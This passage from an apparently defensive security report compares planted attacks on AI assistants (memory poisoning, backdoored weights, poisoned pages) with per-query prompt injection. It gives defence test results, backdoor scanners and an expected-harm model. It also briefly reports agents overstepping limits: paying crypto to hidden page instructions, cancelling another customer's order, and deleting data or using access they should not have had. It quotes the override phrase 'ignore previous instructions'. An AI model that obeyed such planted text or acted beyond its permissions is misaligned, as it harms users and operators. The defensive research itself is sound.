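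### Guardrails tested on stored instructions

Text planted in an agent's memory enters the model's input at least twice, when it first arrives and when the software loads it in a later session. Xie and colleagues tested whether four freely available guardrails, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe, would detect it at either point.

| Guardrail | Caught at planting | Caught at activation |
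|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The activation figures cover only cases in which the agent had saved the planted material and later loaded it. The software may load a note in many sessions, but a guardrail that misses the note once will probably keep missing it until somebody changes the guardrail, because a classifier usually gives the same text the same score.

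The test shows that an operator can't rely on these four guardrails. It is weaker evidence that stored attacks are harder to detect than ordinary injections, because Xie and colleagues did not run the guardrails on comparable attacks that end with the session. Two of the guardrails have only 86 million parameters, and a larger model might do better. Xie and colleagues also don't report false-alarm rates for the test, so PIGuard may have caught more attacks partly because it flags more text in general.

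### Defences against false memories

Another approach is to stop the assistant from saving the false memory in the first place. *Hidden in Memory* tested four defences that change only the assistant's prompt:

- Simple hardening tells the assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content.
- Optimised hardening starts from the same idea, but a program called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the wording to resist attacks that got through.
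- Spotlighting puts labels around outside content to mark it as untrusted, and forbids the assistant to form memories from anything inside them.
- The combined defence uses simple hardening and spotlighting together.

The researchers then let the attacker adapt by repeating the automated search for an attack template with access to the defended prompt. The table shows the share of attempts in which the assistant saved a false memory meant to change what it says. The first column covers the original attack without a defence, and the others cover the adapted attack.

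| Model | No defence | Simple hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 93.2% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 90.4% | 15.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 98.8% | 64.6% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 96.6% | 25.2% | 67.4% | 56.4% |

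For every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least one defence kept the adapted attack to 3% or less, but which defence worked best depended on the model. Optimised hardening protected GPT-5.4 well and Kimi K2.6 badly, while spotlighting did the reverse. An operator who switches models therefore has to retest the defence.

Testing only against a fixed attack can also mislead operators into thinking a model is well protected. Optimised hardening had cut the rate to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6 and 0.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro before the attacker adapted.

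The researchers also tried to detect the attack in the document itself by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the assistant's internal activations while it read clean and poisoned documents. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. A separate language model that scanned documents to find and remove the attack text scored above 0.96 for locating it.

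These results suggest that poisoned documents can be detected if someone checks them before the assistant reads them. However, the probes need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. A probe trained on one model also did no better than guessing on another until the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' activations, which raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.85.

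If a second model extracts memories after the conversation, it may receive only the assistant's reply. A defence at that stage then has to detect the false statement without the attack text around it.

### Filtering data before training

Yan and colleagues had fair success detecting poisoned examples before training. The answers in these examples often don't fit their instructions, so the team had ChatGPT rate the quality of all 52,002 training examples and kept only those that scored well. They borrowed the method from AlpaGasus, which aimed to train a better Alpaca on less data.

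Before filtering, each dataset contained about 520 poisoned examples, or 1%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What the poison taught | Examples kept | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 9,139 | 0.03% | about 3 |
| Inserting code | 9,142 | 0.07% | about 6 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 9,148 | 0.13% | about 12 |
| Negative about Biden | 9,170 | 0.15% | about 14 |
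| Negative about abortion | 9,199 | 0.70% | about 64 |
| Positive about abortion | 9,217 | 0.90% | about 83 |
| Positive about Biden | 9,260 | 1.14% | about 106 |

In the first four cases, the filter reduced the attack's effect after training to about the level of a clean model. In the other three, it weakened the attack without stopping it. When the poisoned examples praised Biden, the filter kept about 20% of them and 18% of the clean examples, so it barely separated the two. ChatGPT probably treated favourable answers about Biden as normal, because the clean model already gave them 82.5% of the time.

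The filter also threw away more than 80% of the clean data. A company with millions of examples might accept that loss, but a retailer with 50,000 chats might not. An attacker who writes good answers with a slight slant would probably get more of them past the filter.

Yan and colleagues also tried to counter the poison after training by adding to each prompt a request for accurate and unbiased answers. This had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca. In the poisoned GPT-3.5, it lowered the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

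Adding fair examples on the targeted topic before training worked better. Adding 520 fair examples about Biden to data with about 260 poisoned ones reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13%. The fair examples contain the trigger without the slant, whereas the clean examples that strengthened the backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning* lacked the trigger. The retailer could add fair examples about kettles if it suspected an attack on them, but it can't write fair examples for every product it sells.

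### Scanning a finished model

If the data is out of reach, the operator can examine the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model's files. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often recites its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
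2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes what the model writes.

In the third step, each candidate trigger x gets a score, averaged over the test prompts:

L(x) = γ·L_attn(x) + δ·L_ent(x) + ζ·L_div(x)

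L_attn measures how much the model attends to x while processing the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how varied the model's predictions are, and L_div measures how likely it still is to give its normal answer. γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger tends to make all three terms low, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and then produces a narrow set of unusual outputs.

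Backdoors are easier to discover because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. A fragment is often enough to set one off, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. However, an attacker can train the model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact.

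The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. In the five fixed-sentence cases it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the recited text or ranked it outside the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

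These are good results for the backdoors Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, which have a fixed trigger and come from fine-tuning on poisoned data. A trigger that is a topic, such as a brand of kettle, is outside that scope because customers can raise it in many different ways. The scanner would probably also miss a backdoor made by editing neurons, as in Lazarus, because there are no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce.

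The fourth step also depends partly on the attacker's aim, despite the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a mild slant against a brand would require a third. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't help a company that uses a model only through the developer's servers. Matsuoka points out that it also doesn't examine stored memories or the software around the model.

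Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method better suited to topics. They take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't include the trigger. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart they are:

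s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x in one layer, and the sum is over all layers. A high score means the suspect model does something the clean copy did not learn.

In one test, the suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, and the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although ordinary questions about the books did not trigger the backdoor. The disturbance inside the model therefore extended to related subjects even where its answers were normal. This could help the retailer, whose staff would see kettles near the top of the list without having to guess the target.

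The method needs a clean model to start from and a new round of training for every audit, and it produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret. It is unlikely to find a trigger that is a meaningless string, because such a trigger has no related subjects. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, which made the task easier.

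Haselhorst and colleagues also conclude that an attacker can't evade the method without weakening the backdoor. That holds in their results, but an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor. In one version, training the suspect model to resemble the clean one reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The kettle backdoor still slants 120 answers a day even though it works only 40% of the time.

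A detector's score also depends on how its makers define the attack. *LoRAScan* (2026) is designed to detect backdoor prompts from spikes in activations inside an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour. Its 75 test adapters include some labelled "VPI", for Virtual Prompt Injection, but these respond to a fixed phrase rather than a topic. A good score on them would be weak evidence that LoRAScan can detect the attack that Yan and colleagues designed to affect ordinary users.

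### Removal depends on where the attack is

Once the retailer knows something is wrong, the work of cleaning up depends mostly on where the planted material is stored. The times below are rough estimates for the hypothetical retailer.

| Place | What staff must know first | Who can remove it | Time | Copies that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' memories | Which notes are false | Each customer; the retailer's staff | Minutes for one note, days or weeks for many accounts | Backups; later notes based on the false one; saved chats |
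| Retrieval store | Which passages are false | Staff who manage the index; the page's owner | Hours | Duplicate pages; cached answers; memories saved from the page |
| System prompt | What the correct prompt was | The few employees who can edit it | Minutes | Backups; prompts copied into other products |
| Weights | Which earlier version is clean, or how the backdoor works | The developer; an operator who holds the weights | Days to months | Downloaded copies; fine-tuned versions; models trained on its answers |

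A system prompt is the easiest to repair, because staff can restore a copy from before the change without understanding the attack. If they kept no such copy, they have to read the prompt line by line and may miss corrupted examples that have correct answers.

Staff can delete a false passage from a retrieval store and rebuild the index. Each passage comes from a known page, so they can also look for other changes by the same seller. The main difficulty is deciding what is false. A hidden instruction is easy to recognise once somebody looks at the raw text, but to tell whether a voltage is wrong, staff have to compare it with the manufacturer's data.

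Memories are harder to clean because they no longer show where they came from. Xie and colleagues note that a system may summarise what it saves, so searching for the attacker's exact words can fail. Suppose 2,000 customers have a note saying that they prefer the seller's brand, and 600 of those notes came from the hidden sentence on the kettle page. The false notes look just like the 1,400 genuine ones, so deleting all 2,000 would remove the attack but also the real preferences. If the software had recorded which page the assistant was reading when it saved each note, staff could delete little more than the 600.

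### Repairing the weights

The simplest remedy is still to go back to a trusted version of the model and fine-tune it again on clean data, which staff can do without knowing the trigger.

Repairing a backdoored model in place requires finding the part of the network that causes the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers found internal features that distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. However, these features did not necessarily control the switch, and removing certain other features suppressed it. A repair team could therefore delete a feature that detects the trigger almost perfectly and still leave the harmful behaviour intact.

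Some methods are designed to remove backdoors when the trigger is unknown. Matsuoka reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training, improved removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes exploiting mechanisms that an unknown backdoor shares with a dummy one. After any such repair, staff who still don't know the trigger can't test the model with it. If the model behaves normally, the repair may have worked, or the staff may not have set off the backdoor.

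A company that rents its model can't repair the weights. It can switch providers or try to suppress the backdoor from outside the model. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested one way to suppress a backdoor, on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*. They added correctly answered examples, with explanations, to each query. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0.2% on sorting questions by type, but only from 99% to 53% on judging film reviews.

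The company would also have to include the examples in every query, because the backdoor stays in the model. On the question-sorting task, the examples lowered the model's accuracy on normal questions from 96.8% to 89%. The method suits tasks with a fixed set of correct labels better than open conversation, where no short list of examples can cover what customers might ask.

### Why closing the entry point is not enough

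The retailer can end a per-query attack by blocking the attacker, because each new effect requires a new message. Blocking the attacker in a planted attack stops only further planting, because the retailer's own software loads the material already planted, using permissions it needs for normal work. Cleaning the kettle page isn't enough either, because it prevents about 20 new false notes a day but leaves the 600 old ones in place.

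The retailer also has to close the entry point first, then remove every copy it can find, and check old backups before using them. If staff delete the notes before they clean the page, the assistant will save new ones. If they clean the page and the notes but later restore a backup from the previous week, the planted text and the notes will both return.

### Why a planted attack can be an easier target

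In some respects, a planted attack is easier to deal with than repeated injection because it leaves something to examine. Staff can copy a suspicious model file, prompt or document and study it for weeks. A filter on live messages has to classify each message almost immediately, and there may be no chance to correct a mistake. The Microsoft scanner's 510 attempts to make a model recite its training data are practical as a single check before deployment, but would be far too slow to run on every customer's question.

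An absent attacker also can't respond to what the defenders learn. The author of a backdoored model can test it against every scanner available at release, but not against later ones. Once someone identifies the file as backdoored, a hosting site can remove it and other operators can search their systems for exact copies. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, replacing it once protects every customer.

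A backdoor in a deployed model doesn't change unless somebody changes the model, whereas attackers can reword per-query injections. Brodt and colleagues observe that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as developers update their models and filters, but that the underlying weakness persists. A defender who has blocked one wording therefore has to expect another. In *Hidden in Memory*, for example, the adapted attack got past the optimised hardening of Kimi K2.6 in most attempts.

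This advantage is greatest when there is one authoritative copy, such as a system prompt or a model on the developer's servers. It is smaller for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded and altered. It is smallest for memories. The kettle page may have produced 600 differently worded notes in 600 accounts, so staff who find one note can't find the others by searching for its exact text.

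## Is a planted attack more dangerous than per-query injection?

Yan and colleagues argued that it is, at least for backdoors like theirs, which affect ordinary users and, in their view, are more persistent and harder to detect than injected text. Applied to planted attacks in general, the argument has five premises:

1. The harm grows with the service's traffic, not with the attacker's effort.
2. The victims are ordinary users.
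3. The attack continues after the attacker has lost access.
4. The operator notices it later.
5. It costs more to undo.

Each of the five premises is true of only some planted attacks. Even if all five were true of every planted attack, they would not settle the question, because they leave out the chance that the attacker fails to plant anything. Here, "more dangerous" means doing more harm on average, counting failed attempts as zero harm.

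### Traffic and the attacker's effort

An attacker who types injections into the retailer's assistant must send a new message for each attempt. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 1,200 successes take about 12,000 messages. A backdoor triggered by a product needs no messages from the attacker, and if the shop's traffic doubles, the number of slanted answers doubles.

However, a program can easily send 12,000 messages. Google reported in April 2026 that attackers had begun to automate their operations with AI agents, which makes attacks take less effort. If this continues, the effort required will hardly limit either kind of attack.

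A planted attack is more dangerous than per-query injection mainly because the operator can limit direct injection with rate limits and bans, but can't use them against the customers who set off a backdoor. This claim doesn't hold for a backdoor with a secret phrase, because having more customers doesn't lead to more activations.

### Harm to ordinary users

Direct injection can harm bystanders too. For example, GPT-Red got the vending machine's agent to cancel another customer's order. If an agent can read a whole customer database, one successful message could expose thousands of people's records. A backdoor that biases advice about kettles, by comparison, affects one customer at a time.

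Ordinary users are still easier to harm through a planted attack, because they don't know that anything is wrong. If a shopper tricks the assistant into giving a 90% discount, the loss appears in the retailer's accounts. But a customer who buys the wrong kettle because of slanted advice may never complain, and neither the customer nor the retailer would have a record of the better advice. The harm can therefore go unnoticed, but this doesn't show that it is large for each person.

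### Access, luck and feedback

Anyone with an account can try direct injection, but planting an attack usually takes access or luck. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who deliberately publish misleading material hoping to spoil future models, some to protest the use of artists' work. It notes that AI companies filter and review their data, so poisoning a commercial system takes much more than a misleading Wikipedia paragraph.

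For leading commercial models, this is probably the best argument against the claim, but it is weaker for smaller targets. The same article suggests that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more attractive to attackers, because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The retailer's 50,000 chats are one such dataset.

Making a backdoored model is also cheap. Paxton-Fear's took ten examples and less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones, according to Digital Trends. The hard part is getting a company to use the model. An attacker who doesn't care which company uses it can offer it to many. If each of 14 companies independently had a 5% chance of adopting it, the attacker would have a 51% chance of reaching at least one, though the risk to any one company would still be 5%.

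An absent attacker also gets no feedback, and so can't correct a mistake, unless the target is a public chatbot, which the attacker can question like any other user. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web article in which they claimed to be the best hot-dog eater in the profession. Less than 24 hours later, the journalist questioned leading chatbots and found them repeating the claim.

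Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the article through web search, since developers don't normally retrain a model overnight. The case shows that an outsider can plant a false page and check the result within a day. It is little evidence about poisoned training data, where the attacker may have to wait months to learn whether the attack worked. An outsider also couldn't check a false memory in someone else's account.

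### Poisoned pages

A poisoned web page can also reach many users. Brodt and colleagues write that indirect injection "scales independently of attacker effort". This undermines part of the contrast that Yan and colleagues draw between their backdoor and indirect injection.

A poisoned page is itself a planted attack, so the objection doesn't undermine the contrast between planted and per-query attacks. It does show that an attacker can get much of the reach of a backdoor without changing the weights or the training data.

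How much harm such a page does depends on how often models follow its instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". From these matches and those from two other search services, they confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. They then had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

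The rate was 0.6% for closed-source models and reached 8% for small models that received only the page's plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes signs that an instruction was hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible to people. The researchers tested only summaries, so an agent that can make payments might behave differently. The instructions came from real pages and many were crude, so a careful attacker could succeed more often.

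One campaign targeted AI agents that can make payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a site offering a fake software library, with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's tests, four of 26 models paid. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but never the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that the attack had worked on anyone.

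### How long attacks last before anyone notices

Poisoned pages can stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

This figure probably overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because a search on a single date is more likely to catch long-lived injections than brief ones and misses any removed earlier. When the researchers rechecked injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about 34% were gone, for example because a job listing had closed. Many injections therefore last for months, but a large share disappear even if nobody detects them.

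The best-known planted attacks ended much sooner. The altered Grok prompt lasted less than a day and the tampered Claude Code extension about 11 hours. In March 2026, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, which connects many AI agent frameworks to language models, was available on the Python package site PyPI for three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

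These cases contradict the premise that operators always notice planted attacks later. But they are a biased sample, because an attack's duration can be reported only if someone finds the attack. All three were also conspicuous, either because their replies were public or because they involved tampered software, which security companies routinely inspect. A mild slant in private chats would not be exposed in either way. Late discovery is plausible given the evidence that filters miss such attacks, but nobody has measured discovery times for backdoors in commercial services.

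LiteLLM also shows that a short exposure can be enough. The package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours. Some were probably repeat or automated downloads, so fewer organisations would have been compromised.

### What the incident record shows

Sceptics can point out that there is little evidence of anyone poisoning the training data of a commercial service. They can also point out that most observed attacks are prompt injection, though this holds for demonstrations and not for incidents that caused harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of incidents with AI agents from January 2025 to October 2026. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use.

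62 of those 72 incidents involved no attacker. Typically, an agent doing its assigned task deleted the wrong data or used access it should not have had. Deliberate attacks of either kind are therefore a small part of the known harm from agents.

These figures can't show how common backdoors are, because Wang and colleagues left out incidents that nobody could reproduce without training a model. They do provide some evidence about planted tools and software, because the researchers rebuilt many of the incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models in them. Depending on the model, the agents caused the reported harm in 49% to 73% of runs with a malicious or altered component, but in only 0% to 28% of runs with injected instructions. The difference could arise because an agent that uses a malicious tool may never have to make a suspicious decision. There were only 13 replications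 with such components, compared with 43 with injected instructions.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in August 2026 for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of the OWASP project, compared its experts' votes with 6,639 incident records. The experts placed prompt injection first of 20 risks and persistent memory poisoning fourth, but the two risks ranked twelfth and sixteenth by number of incidents.

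The incident ranks are too uncertain to show whether prompt injection or memory poisoning is more common. The plausible range was 4th to 18th for prompt injection and 6th to 20th for memory poisoning. Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many real cases of data and model poisoning their method misses, and they ranked that category by the experts' votes alone. Most of the records came from databases of software flaws, and a listed flaw may not have harmed anyone.

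The same problem affects Help Net Security's headline claim that prompt injection drives most agent failures in production. The OWASP report behind it draws on listed flaws and vendors' warnings as well as breaches, which may be why it gives prompt injection a much larger role than Wang and colleagues found among incidents with real harm.

Both sides also use "prompt injection" to cover attacks that require the attacker to keep sending messages and planted attacks that don't, such as a poisoned page or a false memory. A count by technique is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks required continued messages. The objection mainly applies to backdoors and poisoned training data.

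| Attack | What people have observed | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in web pages | 15,387 injections, many of them meant to deter AI systems | Little; models rarely obeyed in tests |
| False memories | More than 50 prompts from 31 companies | Attempts counted, effects not measured |
| Altered system prompt | Grok in May 2025 | Unwanted public replies |
| Tampered software around the model | LiteLLM, the Claude Code extension, fake model repositories | Malicious code reached users' computers |
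| Poisoned training data or backdoored weights in a commercial service | No reliable count | Unknown |

Most of the planted web text is fairly harmless. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, 8,469 injections were meant to make a model produce garbage, about 4,100 to protect content from reuse, and only 13 to extract data. Google's search found mostly pranks, advertising and experiments, and few advanced attempts at theft. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a low level.

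The security company Forcepoint found more serious attempts, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thinks the repeated wording across sites points to organised tools.

False memories have moved from research to real use, but the harm is less certain. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed a research attack as a hazard, meaning a possible future harm. A year later, the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* classed the "Summarize with AI" prompts as an incident because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. Attempts alone don't show that harm occurred,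 and the AI-generated entry also wrongly reports the 50 prompts as more than 50 companies.

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives a figure for how often training data is poisoned. Vectra AI sells security products, so it has little reason to play down the threat. The real case it cites is malware in a popular Hugging Face repository, apparently the fake OpenAI model described earlier, in which the attack used an ordinary script rather than poisoned data.

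The lack of known cases should reassure an operator more if a larger share of backdoors would become public, but nobody knows that share. If it were one in ten, there could have been 28 backdoors and still a 5% chance that nobody had heard of any. If it were nine in ten, even two unknown cases would be unlikely. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none, though it is a reason not to assume that backdoors are common.

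### When one repair ends the attack

A planted attack can be easy to stop if all users depend on one copy of the altered component. xAI, for example, ended the Grok incident for all users by restoring one prompt.

The evidence suggests that removing a planted attack at its source ends it only where no copies remain. Removing the malicious LiteLLM package from PyPI stopped new downloads, but everyone who had already installed it still had to clean up. Similarly, in the case of the "Summarize with AI" prompts, Microsoft (2026) says that several behaviours reported in Copilot no longer occur, but it still advises users to review their saved memories and delete entries they don't recognise.

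Finding out who needs to do this can also be difficult. Microsoft published searches that help a company identify employees who clicked such links, but the searches cover at most 30 days of data. A memory saved two months ago could still influence an assistant, even though the searches would no longer find the click.

Per-query attacks can also depend on a single flaw. Microsoft ended Reprompt with one fix to Copilot, and users had no planted text to remove. A planted attack therefore takes more work to undo if it has spread into many accounts, computers or model files, but perhaps no more if it sits in one prompt.

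### A simple model of expected harm

The objections can be combined in a rough calculation. The formula and the example are only an illustration, not an estimate from any study:

expected affected conversations = chance of planting × conversations per day × share meeting the trigger × activation rate × days of exposure

Suppose an attacker tries to backdoor the retailer's assistant so that it disparages a brand of toaster. The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and 0.1% of them concern the brand. The backdoor works 40% of the time, the rate that Yan and colleagues reached with 52 poisoned examples. Staff remove it after 30 days. If the attacker succeeds in planting it, the number of affected conversations is

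100,000 × 0.1% × 40% × 30 = 1,200

If a planted attack would be expected to succeed 1,200 times once in place, a 5% chance of planting it gives 60 expected successes. An attacker who makes 1,000 direct attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, can expect 100, which is more than the planted attack. The two would be equal if the chance of planting were 100/1,200, or about 8.3%. Two independent attempts at planting, each with a 5% chance, would be enough to exceed that, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.75%.

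The two attacks also differ in how much their outcomes vary. The direct attacker will almost certainly succeed between 70 and 130 times. The planted attack has a 95% chance of affecting no conversations and a 5% chance of affecting 1,200. A retailer that could cope with 100 bad conversations but not with 1,200 might reasonably worry more about the planted attack, even though it affects fewer conversations on average.

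The result also depends on how often direct injection succeeds. GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce half a success on average, and planting would need only a 0.04% chance of success to match that. Better resistance to injection therefore makes planted attacks relatively more dangerous, unless the operator also improves its control over data and models.

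### Changing the exposure time

Exposure time has a large effect because each extra day adds 40 affected conversations if the backdoor is in place. The table holds the other assumptions fixed and compares the backdoor with the 100 direct successes.

| Days of exposure | Affected if planting succeeds | Expected at a 5% chance of planting | Chance of planting needed to match 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
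| 1 | 40 | 2 | Impossible |
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 60 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% |
| 180 | 7,200 | 360 | 1.4% |
| 365 | 14,600 | 730 | 0.7% |

The backdoor can't match the direct attack if staff check answers about each brand every day, even if planting it is certain to succeed. If nobody notices it for six months, a 1.4% chance of planting it successfully is enough to match the direct attack. This comparison somewhat understates the direct attack, which could also continue for six months, though the attacker would have to keep sending messages and avoid being blocked.

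### Changing the harm per conversation

Some affected conversations cost more than others. Suppose bad advice about a toaster costs a customer $5 on average, while a shopper who tricks the assistant into a large discount costs the retailer $50. Over 30 days, the expected harm is $300 from the backdoor and $5,000 from direct injection. The backdoor would have to stay in place for 500 days to cause $5,000 in expected harm.

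If the backdoor instead steals card details, causing $500 of harm per conversation, its expected harm is $30,000. But the thefts would attract attention. If complaints led staff to the backdoor after three days, the expected harm would fall to $3,000, less than that of the direct attack.

The factors in the formula therefore affect one another. An attacker can choose a more common trigger or a more harmful payload, but either may shorten the exposure. Multiplying the highest plausible values together would describe an attack that hardly anyone could carry out.

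### A page with fewer readers each day

The seller's poisoned page needs a different formula, because fewer people ask about a product as it gets older. Let R be the number of conversations that use the page on the first day, r the share by which this falls each day, a the activation rate and T the number of days. The total is

affected conversations = R × a × (1 − (1 − r)ᵀ) / r

Suppose 200 conversations use the page on the first day, the number falls by 5% a day, and the assistant follows the planted text 10% of the time. The seller is allowed to edit the page, so planting is certain to succeed. The page then affects about 314 conversations in 30 days, compared with an expected 60 from the backdoor and 100 from direct injection. Its total can't exceed 400 however long it stays up, so the backdoor, which adds an expected two conversations a day, would catch up after about 200 days.

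In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, closed-source models followed such text only 0.6% of the time. At that rate, the page would affect about 19 conversations in 30 days. A false voltage would probably work more often than an instruction, since the assistant only has to accept it as true. For the retailer, the attack that needs no special access could therefore be the most dangerous of the three or the least, depending on how the assistant treats what it reads.

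### When the claim holds

A planted attack is more dangerous than a series of direct attempts if

p × N × s × a × T × h > n × q × k

On the left, p is the chance of planting the attack, N is the number of conversations per day, s is the share of those conversations that meet the trigger, a is the activation rate, T is the number of days of exposure, and h is the harm per affected conversation. On the right, n is the number of direct attempts, q is their success rate, and k is the harm per success.

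A topic backdoor with a 5% chance of getting into the retailer's assistant is more dangerous than per-query injection if it would stay there for six months and each affected conversation does as much harm as a direct success. The same backdoor is not more dangerous if staff find it within 30 days. Nor are most backdoors with a secret phrase, because s is close to zero until somebody supplies the phrase.

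## How persistence changes the risk assessment of a product

The expected harm of a planted attack grows each day it goes undetected. Common methods for rating security flaws mostly leave out how long an attack goes undetected, and some also leave out how many people it affects. A company that ranks its repairs by these ratings alone may therefore prioritize a flaw whose effects end with the session over one that lets an attacker plant a persistent attack.

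### One flaw scored twice

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) is the current specification of CVSS, the standard for rating software flaws. FIRST is a US non-profit that helps security incident teams. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, supports this version. Scores run from 0 to 10, and 7 or more counts as high. The base score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity (whether information can be trusted) and availability.

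Suppose the retailer's assistant obeys some customer instructions that conflict with its system prompt. A shopper could use this flaw in a per-query attack to make the assistant cancel another customer's order. The shopper could also use it in a stored attack, by getting the assistant to save a false voltage in a shared file of product notes that it later consults for other customers.

Most of the base metrics are the same for both. The shopper attacks over the internet, needs no special conditions, and leaks no data. Anyone can open a customer account, so the account doesn't count as a privilege. Only User Interaction and the integrity impact might differ.

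For the cancelled order, User Interaction is "none", because the other customer does nothing. FIRST rates most stored cross-site scripting as "passive", because the victim has to open the altered page. By analogy, the false voltage is also "passive", because it misleads people only when they ask about the kettle. An analyst could also argue for "none", since the file is wrong before any customer reads it.

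The integrity impact is "low" if the attacker can change only a little and the change has no direct, serious consequence. A wrong voltage could start a fire, so an analyst could justify "high". The standard's scoring table gives these results:

| Use of the flaw | User Interaction | Integrity impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels another customer's order | None | Low | 6.9 (medium) |
| Saves a false voltage | Passive | Low | 5.3 (medium) |
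| Saves a false voltage | None | Low | 6.9 (medium) |
| Saves a false voltage | Passive | High | 7.1 (high) |
| Saves a false voltage | None | High | 8.7 (high) |

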